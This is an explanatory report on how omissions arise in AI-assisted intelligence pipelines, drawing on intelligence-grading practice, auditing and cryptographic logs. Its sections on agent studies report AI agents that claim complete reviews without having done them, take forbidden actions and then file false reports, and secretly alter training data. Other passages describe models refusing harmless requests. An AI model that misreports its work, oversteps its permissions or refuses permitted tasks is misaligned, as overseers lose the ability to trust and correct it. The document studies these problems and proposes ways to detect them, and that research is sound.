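Two other results count against a purely technical explanation. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which it shouldn't have done if the Chinese models were simply worse. ChatGLM, released before the 2023 rules took effect, also refused far less often than the later Chinese models. But ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish a cause.

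R1's reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that the model had recognised the topic, but the keywords came from the question, so the reasoning may have mostly repeated them.

Safety tuning is another possible explanation. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones that look sensitive. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without mobilising anyone. Yet when asked to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled them as not mobilising people 95.2% of the time. So the models could tell the difference but didn't act on it. This could be because developers were cautious about vague laws, because safety tuning also affected harmless requests, or because of the training data. The researchers say their design can't separate these causes. The American models also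 refused more often when a request concerned China, which suggests that Chinese law isn't the whole explanation.

Outputs alone rarely show whether material was left out deliberately. C4's blocklist removed text in African American English at a higher rate than text in other dialects, but nothing suggests that its builders intended this. Better evidence comes from records of what people decided, such as filter rules, instructions to the model or a regulator's statements.

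### Agents that leave failures out of their reports

A model can also leave out facts about its own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

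In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The researchers called it an omission if the report didn't disclose this, and an overclaim if the report said the review was complete. Of the incomplete runs, 27.5% were omissions and 52.8% were overclaims, and only 19.6% admitted the gap. The table gives the results for six of the models:

| Model | Runs with unread files | Of these: omission | Overclaim | Admission |
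|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 0% | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 66% | 10% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 13% | 52% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 22% | 63% | 15% |

Agents that left files unread missed more of the defects the researchers had planted. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but they had at least warned their users.

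These rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the researchers designed tasks that demand thoroughness, mainly by testing Claude Opus. They suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, but they didn't test this. If they are right, an agent could behave this way without having any aim that conflicts with the user's.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, studied something closer to concealment. They gave four openly available models simulated tasks in which one fact, such as a line in a policy, decided whether the agent was allowed to take an action. After reading that fact, the agents took the forbidden action in 2% to 13% of runs. An AI judge then compared their reports with the log and labelled them as candid, omitting the action or misrepresenting it. Only misrepresentation counted as false,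 so these rates exclude plain omissions:

| Model | Took the forbidden action | Reports that were then false |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 13% | 5% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% |

Multiplying the two columns suggests that about 0.4% to 2% of runs ended in a false report about a forbidden action. Often the agent had acted first and then asked for permission as if it hadn't. When the user refused, it reported that it had been unable to complete the task. Reports were false in 70% of cases with such a late request and 8% of the others. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause, because showing the agent its true activity log only reduced false reports after late requests from 80% to 71%.

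Developers report similar behaviour in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. Fayyazi and colleagues cite OpenAI's card for a preview of GPT-5.6, which describes a model marking an equation as "computed and verified" when it knew this was untrue. Anthropic says in its card for Claude Opus 5 that it found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

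According to *Section 4a*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring found dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of outputs during internal use. In one example, the model claimed to be doing a trial run while it posted a real comment online. This rate isn't comparable with the 80% of incomplete reviews that misled the user, because the model has nothing to hide in most ordinary use and monitoring can miss dishonest behaviour.

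Complaints from users have the same weakness, because users can't object to an omission they haven't noticed. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of the user reports studied involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier study of developers' conversations identified misreporting only when the developer objected.

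A log can prove that a report is false, but *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) notes that it doesn't necessarily show what the agent believed when it wrote the report. Fayyazi and colleagues describe the closest case to a model with aims of its own. In a staged test, a model secretly replaced data in a training run with zeros, reported no errors, and disclosed the change only when questioned directly. None of these studies shows a model dropping other people's documents from a brief to serve its own aims, so that remains a hypothesis.

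### Narrow suppression and average scores

Ordinary bias tends to follow general features of a text, such as its dialect, its length or where a fact appears. Suppression can depend on a condition that somebody chose, such as one firm's name. Let $q$ be the share of relevant documents that meet the condition, $r_q$ the recall for those documents and $r$ the recall for the rest. Then

$$\text{overall recall} = (1-q)\,r + q\,r_q$$

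Suppose the haulage firm appears in 0.5% of the relevant documents, and the pipeline drops all of these but keeps 90% of the others. Overall recall is then 89.6%, too close to 90% for anyone to notice the difference. A random test set of 200 relevant documents would have a 37% chance of containing no mention of the firm. Blocker documents have a similarly narrow effect, since the search never returned them for unrelated questions.

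To test for suppression, testers therefore have to guess or search for the condition that triggers it, for example with pairs of inputs that differ only in the firm's name. Even a narrow gap doesn't prove intent. The collector that rejects a ministry's CSV files has an equally narrow gap, and its average scores would hardly change either.

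## How intelligence analysts and auditors handle sources and gaps

Intelligence agencies and auditors dealt with incomplete information long before AI. Most of the agencies' rules cover how far to trust a report they have received. Fewer cover reports that never arrive, but the rules that do are more useful for finding omissions. Auditors have a separate test for missing items.

### The Admiralty code

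During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a way to grade incoming reports, now usually called the Admiralty code. NATO forces still use it. Whoever evaluates a report gives it a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, lists the US Army's labels:

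| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source has been right before, and the number on how well the content fits everything else known. Evaluators are supposed to judge the two separately, because a habitual liar can tell the truth and a trusted source can pass on a false rumour.

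Suppose a provincial newspaper in the analyst's region reports that fuel lorries entered a border garrison on three nights. The paper is usually right but has made mistakes, so it gets a B. Nobody else has reported the lorries, but they fit customs records that show more fuel going to two of the garrisons. The report is therefore probably true, which earns it a 2 and makes the full grade B2. If a satellite photograph later shows the lorries, the number changes to 1 and the letter stays the same. The same story from a social media account that nobody has seen before would be an F2.

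F and 6 mean there is no basis for a judgment, not that the report is worse than an E or a 5. A new source gets an F because it has no record, and news unlike anything seen before gets a 6. A filter that kept only reports graded C3 or better would discard every first report from a new source about an unprecedented event.

### How consistently people use the grades

In practice, people rarely keep the two scales apart. Samet describes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of the reports sent during a US Army field exercise. Many reports had no grade at all. Of the grades that officers did assign, 87% had the same position on both scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2. The officers weren't necessarily careless, since reliable sources tend to send true reports. But when three quarters of graded reports have the same grade, it does little to separate the good ones from the bad. Irwin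 and Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, suggest that B2 is a safe choice because it sounds positive without sounding overconfident.

In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace compared the grades that officers gave on an intelligence course with the official answers. The officers chose a different letter about one time in seven and a different number about half the time. A flowchart that led them through the decision made no difference.

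Samet tested how 37 Army captains, near the end of a course for military intelligence officers, interpreted the grades they received. They did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, two reports each predicted an attack on a different camp, and the captains had to choose the more likely attack from the grades alone, say A3 against C1. They chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. When Samet gave them one half of a grade and asked them to estimate the other, only 10 of the 37 treated the two halves as independent. The rest expected a C source to send information graded 3.

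The captains agreed closely on how to rank the grades, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains, but they disagreed about what the grades meant in absolute terms. On average, they gave a B2 report an 81% chance of being true. But "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" each ranged from a 40% chance to an 80% chance, depending on the captain. Samet also excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because their answers were incoherent, so the results may make the code look clearer than it is.

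Later research has focused on whether a person interprets the same grade the same way twice. Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues found in 2023 that analysts were more consistent when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 or E1. Their measure of consistency may have favoured extreme answers, which A1 and E5 tend to produce. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, therefore used a different measure and larger samples, with 74 analysts and 175 non-experts. Participants were most consistent on moderately matched grades, such as A3, and less consistent when the letter and number either conflicted or matched completely. The new measure slightly penalises extreme answers, which could explain some of the difference between the results. Both studies found that people struggle to interpret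 grades consistently when the letter and number conflict outright.

Interpreting the same rating inconsistently can cause omissions. Kelly and colleagues found that people were more likely to use information they judged accurate. An analyst who reads A5 as promising one day and worthless the next may include one report and leave out a similar one.

### What Directives 203 and 206 require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for the finished reports that analysts send to officials. Under its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Directive 203, analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources, considering factors such as how complete a source is, how old its information is, and whether an adversary may be hiding information or planting false information. The directive also defines words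 for likelihood numerically, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. Samet had similarly proposed replacing the letter and number on incoming reports with a single probability that the report is true.

Under Directive 203, analysis should draw on all relevant information available, and the offices that produce it should identify critical gaps and work with collectors to fill them. If analysts use an assumption to bridge an important gap, their report should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Analysts must also consider contrary information. Their reports should assess plausible alternative hypotheses and name indicators, meaning observations that would make an alternative more or less likely.

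ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source in the reports it covers. The note should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. If a source is a web page that may change, the agency normally has to keep a record of it for at least a year. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, and on which of them corroborate or contradict each other.

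These rules would improve most AI-written briefs, but they make some omissions harder to see. Directive 206 allows optional citations for background reading, but not ones meant only to show how widely the analyst searched. This keeps reports short, but because the endnotes list what the analyst used, a reader can't tell whether the analyst checked the local press and found nothing or never checked it. Agencies also remove the sourcing from reports intended for public release, so a pipeline that collects the public versions gets judgments without their sources.

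Directive 203 has a similar effect on recurring reports, such as daily crisis updates, which should note any change in their judgments but needn't say when nothing has changed. If Tuesday's update doesn't mention the border, the reader will probably assume that nothing has changed there. But the update would look the same if a filter had dropped every report from the border on Monday night.

Following the rules also doesn't guarantee a good report. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three tests that agencies have used: whether the report met the standards, whether its assessments were accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. He considers none of them perfect. A brief could omit a coup and still be well sourced and accurate in every sentence.

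### What happens when a model merges graded reports

A language model that summarises several reports can leave out their grades. Suppose the analyst's model receives the newspaper's B2 report about the fuel lorries and an E4 message from an unreliable online channel that says troops will follow. It writes, "Fuel and troops are moving to the border, according to several reports." This presents both claims with the same confidence. Samet's captains gave a B2 report an 81% chance of being true and an E4 report 24%. The merged sentence is true only if both claims are, so its probability can't be higher than 24%.

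Merging can also make one report look like several. Suppose five newspapers reprint an agency story whose only source was a ministry spokesman. A summary that says "five outlets report" suggests five independent confirmations. Samet noticed that the code itself has a related problem, because a few sources can confirm each other by repeating the same highly improbable claim, which an evaluator might then rate 1.

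The cost of this error can be calculated with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence arrives. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, an article on the CIA's website, describes a trial in which analysts judged only how strongly each new item favoured one hypothesis over another, and a computer did the rest:

$$R = P \times L$$

$P$ is the odds before the new item and $R$ the odds after it. $L$ is the likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the item if the first hypothesis is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the second is. If an agency story is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, $L$ is 3. Starting from even odds, five independent stories of this kind would raise the odds to $3^5$, or 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If all five come from the same spokesman, the odds are only about 3 to 1, or 75%. (The reprints may add slightly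 to this, since an editor might have refused to run a story that looked wrong.)

Following Directive 206 would prevent much of this, because an analyst who cites the most original source would cite the agency story once. A model can do the same only if it can tell that the five articles come from one story, which may not be clear from their text. Attaching a record of its origin to each document would help.

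SC Media argues that AI-written assessments are risky because they look like the work of an analyst who has followed the standards. A model can easily write "We assess with moderate confidence" even if nothing has assessed the evidence. A human author can be asked which source supports a judgment, but there may be no record of which source supports a judgment written by a model. SC Media therefore calls for a source for each claim, a stated basis for each expression of confidence, and a mark that separates retrieved facts from the model's inferences. It considers a list of sources at the end inadequate because the reader can't tell which claim depends on which source. These requirements are sensible, but the article includes no measurements of how often AI-written assessments fail them.

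According to Federal News Network, a US standard that ODNI signed in December 2024 explains how to cite AI-generated reporting and AI services, including classification models. Readers can see from such a citation that a model was involved, but the citation wouldn't by itself show what the model had discarded.

The CIA's AI-written report, announced in April 2026, shows that these questions have become practical. Semafor reports that the agency's deputy director expects AI "co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. The announcement is evidence that the CIA uses AI to write reports, but not that this one left anything out.

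### Collection requirements and stated gaps

Even a perfect record of every grade wouldn't show what was missing, because analysts can only grade the items they receive. Every report behind the analyst's brief could be graded A1, and the brief could still lack half of what she needed. To find the gaps, she needs some idea, from a source other than the brief, of what it should contain.

One source of such an idea is a list of collection requirements, the questions that an agency wants its collectors to answer. The US government sets its priorities at national level through a framework that has its own entry, Directive 204, in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*. The analyst can write a much smaller list for her region before she sees any documents, and require the brief to report on every question:

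| Question | Result | Sources checked |
|---|---|---|
| Is more fuel reaching the garrisons? | Two reports | Customs data, local press |
| Have troops moved? | Nothing found | Local press, social media |
| Are crews repairing the bridges? | Not known | Local press unavailable since Monday |

An ordinary brief would leave both the second and third rows blank. Here she can see that the pipeline searched for troop movements and found none, but couldn't search for bridge repairs. The third row states a gap, as Directive 203 calls for, and she can act on it, for example by phoning someone in the town.

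The last column should come from the collector's logs, not from the model that writes the brief. In the file-review tests described earlier, agents that had left files unread usually didn't disclose it. The logs have limits too, because a page that loses half its text on the way is still logged as a successful fetch. The list also leaves out any subject that nobody thought to include.

### Competing hypotheses

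Hypotheses can suggest further questions, because each one predicts evidence that should exist if it is true. In the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, first published in 1999, the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer sets out a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations, then asks what she should expect to see, and not to see, if each were true. She compares every piece of evidence with every hypothesis and tries to reject hypotheses instead of looking for support for her favourite. Here is a small invented example for the border:

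| Evidence | If this is an exercise | If this is preparation for an attack |
|---|---|---|
| More fuel arrives | Expected | Expected |
| The government announces an exercise | Expected | Possible, as a cover story |
| The army sets up field hospitals | Unlikely | Expected |

The fuel is the most visible evidence, but both explanations predict it, so it doesn't help to decide between them. The presence or absence of hospitals does help. If the army is preparing an attack, there should be reports of hospitals, so a brief that mentions none counts against that explanation.

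How much it counts depends on the pipeline. Let $s_1$ be the chance that somebody publishes a report of field hospitals if an attack is coming, $s_2$ the chance if it is only an exercise, and $r$ the chance that the pipeline would deliver such a report. Assuming there would be at most one report, the likelihood ratio for seeing none is

$$L = \frac{1 - r\,s_1}{1 - r\,s_2}$$

Suppose $s_1 = 0.9$, $s_2 = 0.05$ and the initial probability of an attack is 50%. In the earlier example of concentrated loss, the pipeline delivered international reports with a probability of 0.92 and local ones with a probability of 0.04. If the international press would carry the report, $L$ is 0.18, and the silence lowers the probability of an attack to about 15%. If only a local newspaper would carry it, $L$ is 0.97, and the probability falls to about 49%. The analyst learns almost nothing from the silence in the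 second case, although her brief looks the same in both.

An analyst can reliably draw conclusions from missing evidence only if she has some idea what share of the relevant material from that kind of source her pipeline keeps. Otherwise, she may mistake a fault in the filter for reassuring news about the border.

### The fault-tree experiment

Heuer doubts that analysts can notice gaps simply by reading carefully, and he cites an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978. They used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, to show why a car might fail to start. Six main branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, and a seventh was labelled "all other problems". Some people saw the whole tree and estimated what share of failures belonged to each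 branch. Others did the same with a tree that lacked three of the six specific branches.

People given the shorter tree should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". People given the full tree put about 8% of failures in that category. When the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism were missing, the share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. When the other three branches were missing, it should have been about 61% but was 23%. People mostly spread the missing failures over the branches they could still see. Asking them to consider what the tree left out helped only partly.

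Experienced mechanics did better, but by Heuer's account they still raised their estimate for other problems only about half as much as they should have. Knowing the subject therefore helps people notice a gap, but they can still underestimate its size.

Some of the effect may come from how people sorted the causes. Someone who saw no branch for the starting system might reasonably have counted a faulty starter under the battery. Gaps are probably harder to notice in a brief than in a fault tree, because few briefs have a heading for everything else. The mechanics had one, and it prompted them to think about other causes.

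The experiment's warning also applies to lists of requirements. The analyst's list of rows for fuel, troops and bridges may look complete to her even though it has no row for hospitals. A colleague who hasn't seen her list could write a second one, and any question on only one list would show her a subject that one of them had overlooked.

### Existence and completeness in auditing

Auditors separate two claims that a company makes when it publishes its accounts: existence, which means that the things listed are real, and completeness, which means that everything that should be listed is there. The two claims need tests that run in opposite directions.

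To test existence, an auditor picks entries in the accounts and works back to the documents behind them. If the accounts list a sale, there should be an order, a delivery note and perhaps a payment. An invented sale will have none of these, or only forged ones. To test completeness, the auditor picks documents and works forward to the accounts. If the warehouse has a signed note for goods that arrived in December, the accounts should show a debt to the supplier. If they don't, the company has left the debt out.

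Testing in the wrong direction finds nothing, however large the sample. Suppose a company has left 5% of its supplier bills out of its accounts. An auditor who checks every debt in the accounts will find that they are all real, because the missing ones aren't there to be picked. An auditor who starts from a random sample of 60 delivery notes has about a 95% chance of picking at least one whose bill is missing:

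$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

Most checks on AI-written text test existence, because they start from a sentence in the output. To find omissions, someone has to start from the source, pick a fact that matters and look for it in the output. Only this kind of test would show that the meeting summary mentioned earlier had replaced a figure with "a large share". Software can do some of this comparison.

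The forward test is harder to apply to a summary than to a set of accounts. Accounting rules determine which transactions belong in the accounts, but what belongs in a summary depends on the reader's purpose. The tester therefore has to decide which facts are important, preferably before reading the summary, since the fault-tree experiment suggests that people find it harder to think of what is missing once they have seen an incomplete version.

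The starting point also matters. Auditors like to start from records made outside the accounts department, such as the warehouse's delivery notes, because a clerk who hid a bill may also have removed it from the department's own files. The analyst has a similar choice, and each starting point can reveal losses at different steps:

| Start from | Steps where the test can find a loss |
|---|---|
| Passages given to the writing model | Summarising |
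| Documents the filter kept | Retrieval, summarising |
| Everything collected | Filtering, retrieval, summarising |
| A record made outside the pipeline, such as a local newspaper's own archive | All of them, including collection |

Starting from the passages is easiest, because they are few and already stored together, but it would miss any losses in collection, filtering or retrieval. In the worked example at the start, those steps lost about six of the analyst's twenty documents before the model wrote anything. Starting from the newspaper's archive would cover those losses too, but she would have to obtain the archive and read the local-language articles she built the pipeline to avoid reading. She also can't find events in the archive that the newspaper never reported, just as an auditor can't use delivery notes to find a cash payment that nobody recorded.

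## Records that show where material came from and whether any is missing

An auditor can rely on the warehouse's delivery notes because the accounts department didn't write them. A pipeline can keep records that serve a similar purpose, and cryptography can make it very hard to change those records later without being caught. But a record can pass a cryptographic check and still leave things out, so it matters exactly what each check proves.

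The analyst might ask whether the provincial newspaper really published the report about fuel lorries (authenticity), whether anyone has changed her copy since (integrity), or whether she has everything the newspaper published about the border that week (completeness). None of these questions is about truth, since an authentic, unaltered report can still be wrong. The tools for checking authenticity and integrity are cheap and well tested. Completeness is harder to prove, and can only be proved relative to a set that somebody has fixed in advance.

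### Hashes, signatures and hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the collector stores an article's hash on arrival, the analyst can hash her copy a month later and compare the two. A match shows that the text hasn't changed since it arrived, but it doesn't show who wrote it.

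A digital signature links the text to a person or organisation. The newspaper creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It computes the signature from the article's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone who held the newspaper's private key signed exactly this text.

Content credentials apply the same idea to photographs, video and other files. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a signed list of statements to the file, such as which device took the picture and which edits followed, together with a hash of the content. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the analyst knows that the holder of a particular key made those statements about this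 exact file. The statements can still be false, and a photograph of a staged scene can have valid credentials. Missing credentials prove little, because many cameras don't add them and many websites strip them on upload. Credentials also can't show whether a set of files is complete. An agency could publish three signed photographs of the border and withhold a fourth that shows a field hospital.

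To protect a whole log, software can link its entries in a hash chain. Each entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Changing or deleting entry 40 changes its hash and every later one, so the stored hashes no longer match. But somebody who controls the whole log can change entry 40 and recompute its hash and all the later ones. They can also cut entries off the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening of AI agents, points out that any beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. So if someone cuts a log of 9,600 rejected documents to 9,000, it looks as if it never had more than 9,000. The remedy is to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere that whoever controls the log can't change them.

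Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, do this by publishing a short commitment to each batch of log entries on a public blockchain. In tests on simulated agent activity, their system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds per entry. Publishing the commitments cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries, so logging the analyst's 9,600 daily rejections would cost about 22 cents a day. The system protects only the entries it has received, and the designers list completeness as a non-goal because they can't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

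### A proof that no record is missing

Completeness can be proved for a fixed, sorted set of records. Suppose a customs office recorded fuel deliveries on 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 March. A data company holds a copy and sells answers to queries, and the analyst doesn't trust it. The office sorts the records by date, hashes each one, and combines the hashes in pairs until one is left:

$$a = H(h_3, h_6), \quad b = H(h_7, h_9), \quad c = H(a, b), \quad \text{root} = H(c, h_{12})$$

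This structure is a Merkle tree. The office publishes only the root and the number of records, which commits it to the whole list.

To prove that the delivery of 7 March is in the tree, the company sends the analyst that record with $h_9$, $a$ and $h_{12}$. She hashes the record to get $h_7$, computes $b$, then $c$, then the root, and compares her result with the published root. For a million records she would need about 20 hashes.

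Now she asks for every delivery from 5 to 10 March. The company returns the records for 6, 7 and 9 March, along with the nearest record on either side, from 3 and 12 March. The route from each record to the root also fixes its place in the list, so she can check that the five records are consecutive. Since they are, and they run from before her range to after it, no delivery in that range is missing.

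If the company leaves out the 7 March delivery, it can still send valid proofs for 6 and 9 March, but these show that the two records are second and fourth in the list, so she can see that one is missing. If it claims that 9 March is third, she computes the wrong value for $b$ and the roots don't match. To cheat successfully, the company would need a different list with the same root, and finding one would mean breaking the hash function.

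With five records, the proof contains the whole collection, but with a million records the company would send the matching records, their two neighbours and at most about 40 hashes.

The proof depends on the office having built the tree honestly. If the office never entered the delivery of 7 March, then 6 and 9 March are neighbours in the tree and the proof succeeds. The proof also depends on the records being sorted by date. If the tree lists them as 3, 6, 9, 12 and 7 March, the company can return 6 and 9 March with 3 and 12 March as neighbours. Those four records are side by side in ascending order, so the proof succeeds even though the tree also contains the record for 7 March.

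In *EVeCA*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat omission and misplacement as the two ways a provider can corrupt such an index. Their system serves blockchains, where many computers hold a full copy of the data. Those computers test the provider by sending it queries whose answers they already know. The analyst has no full copy of the customs records, so she could use this defence only if someone who had one ran the tests.

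### Proofs for search engines

Search is harder to cover because text has no natural order. Deliveries have dates, but no document comes "next" after the last one that mentions fuel. *Verifying Search Results Over Web Collections* (Goodrich, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that avoids this problem for keyword search. A trusted crawler visits the pages, builds an index of which pages contain each word, and publishes a signature for the index. The search engine must then prove that its answers match the signed index.

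Suppose the analyst searches for pages with both "fuel" and "garrison". Let $F$ be the set of pages containing the first word, $G$ the set containing the second, and $I$ the answer. The engine proves that every page in $I$ belongs to both sets, and that nothing outside $I$ does:

$$(F \setminus I) \cap (G \setminus I) = \varnothing$$

A cryptographic tool called an accumulator can prove with a short, fixed-size value that two sets have nothing in common. She therefore doesn't need to download the lists, and the size of the proof doesn't grow with the number of pages in the collection. The proof covers every matching page in the index, but not pages the crawler never visited or a page that mentions "diesel" and "barracks" instead.

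The analyst's pipeline ranks passages by comparing vectors, and proofs for that kind of search are newer. In *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the operator sorts the vectors into lists of similar ones and publishes a commitment to that snapshot. A search examines only the lists closest to the question and ranks their contents by approximate distance. If a customer disputes a result, the operator produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the private data, that the results are exactly what the published procedure gives on the committed snapshot. The design produced proofs up to 22 times faster than encoding each step directly, and checking one takes milliseconds.

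Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, prove a more accurate kind of search, which links each vector to its neighbours and walks along the links towards the question. They measured the cost on a 96-core machine, using the smallest settings that found the true closest vector for more than 90% of questions:

| Vectors in the index | Numbers per vector | Time to prove one search | Time to check the proof |
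|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 128 | 0.80 s | 0.04 s |
| 100 million | 128 | 1.98 s | 0.07 s |
| 1 million | 960 | 36.66 s | 1.94 s |

A larger collection adds little to the proving time, but longer vectors add a lot, and text models tend to use long ones. In a full question-answering system, the setting that gave the best answers took 13.3 seconds to prove each query. At that rate, proving the 40 queries behind a daily brief would take about nine minutes, which seems practical. In the same paper's comparison, V3DB took 29.2 seconds to reach its best result, which was finding the closest vector only half the time.

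These proofs would expose a search company that removed the haulage firm's documents from the analyst's results after committing to its index. They would also expose one that cut the search short to save money or answered from last month's snapshot. But they don't show that she received every relevant document. By the Atlas figures, the search can miss even the closest vector for nearly one question in ten, and the proof still succeeds because the search followed the agreed procedure. The closest vectors may also belong to the wrong documents. Searches using the embedding models that struggled to reach 20% recall on the LIMIT test could still have produced a valid proof for every answer.

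The proofs also don't cover how the operator built the index. Avramov and colleagues guarantee a correct search of the committed index, not of the underlying database, and leave it to other methods to prove that the index is well formed. An operator could therefore include a document's vector but give it no incoming links, in which case the search would never reach that document and every proof would still succeed.

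### Why a valid log can still be incomplete

Logs have the same weakness in a simpler form. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes every check, and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which keeps its own log, shows four from the agent's account, a discrepancy nobody could find from the agent's log alone. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its usual path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account.

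Zhao and colleagues turn this into a short proof. Two different histories of the same month can leave identical logs. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. Any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both histories. But "Every email had approval" is true only in the first, so the rule can't safely confirm or deny it. Signatures don't help, because they cover only what is in the log. Giving an outsider a copy of the latest hash doesn't help either.

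Disproving such a claim can be easier than confirming it. One authenticated email is enough to disprove it if a complete record of approvals contains none for that email. Confirming the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any violation. Similarly, a single unlogged rejection disproves the claim that the analyst's filter logs every document it rejects. Properly signed log entries can't confirm that claim, however many there are.

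Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on working software in *Hearsay*, a preprint that Zhao and colleagues cite. They modified one harness (the program that runs an agent, calls its tools and writes its log) so that it falsified its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's hash chain flagged none of the 28 logs, because none had changed since the harness wrote it. A second log, kept by a separate program that recorded the traffic between harness and model, exposed all 28.

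That was an easy test, because the researchers knew what was false in those runs. In a harder one, they fixed all the rules before running the agents with a different company's model, then checked each log without seeing the original. The comparison caught 29 of 30 omissions, and 64 of 66 alterations of all kinds, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier round, the checks allowed only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, and they wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. Most of these errors occurred because the researchers had not yet listed one harmless condition for every log format. Anyone setting up such a comparison will probably need to spend time finding the harmless differences.

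Two AI models could not reliably tell logs with omissions from honest ones by reading them carefully. When asked whether each log was faithful, one model called 7 of the 14 logs with omissions unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. The other called 8 of 14 logs with omissions unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones.

Dai and colleagues also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its logs in 19 of its 28 runs with one model, though each log read as complete. When the model sent several calls at once, or one in a form the harness didn't accept, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

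A second log also has gaps. A log of the collector's network traffic would show a page that the collector fetched and then lost, but not a website it never contacted. A company that controls both logs can also change both. The researchers could check the model traffic against a third copy, held by the company that ran the model, and all 708 calls matched.

Logs can lose entries through ordinary faults too. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested an agent system whose log was complete when actions ran one at a time. When several processes wrote to the log at once, entries disappeared without an error message:

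| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Making the processes write one at a time reduced the loss to zero, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. These results come from one program on one computer, so other logs may lose far less or nothing. But a pipeline that handles 10,000 documents a day will probably run several processes at once, and its engineers may have tested the log with only one. The program that read Jing's log also skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so it would not have alerted anyone to missing entries either.

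### Counting documents at every step

Most of the analyst's losses don't need advanced cryptography to detect. They need someone to count the documents going into and coming out of each step, and to explain the difference. For each step,

$$\text{unexplained} = \text{documents in} - \text{documents passed on} - \text{documents excluded with a reason}$$

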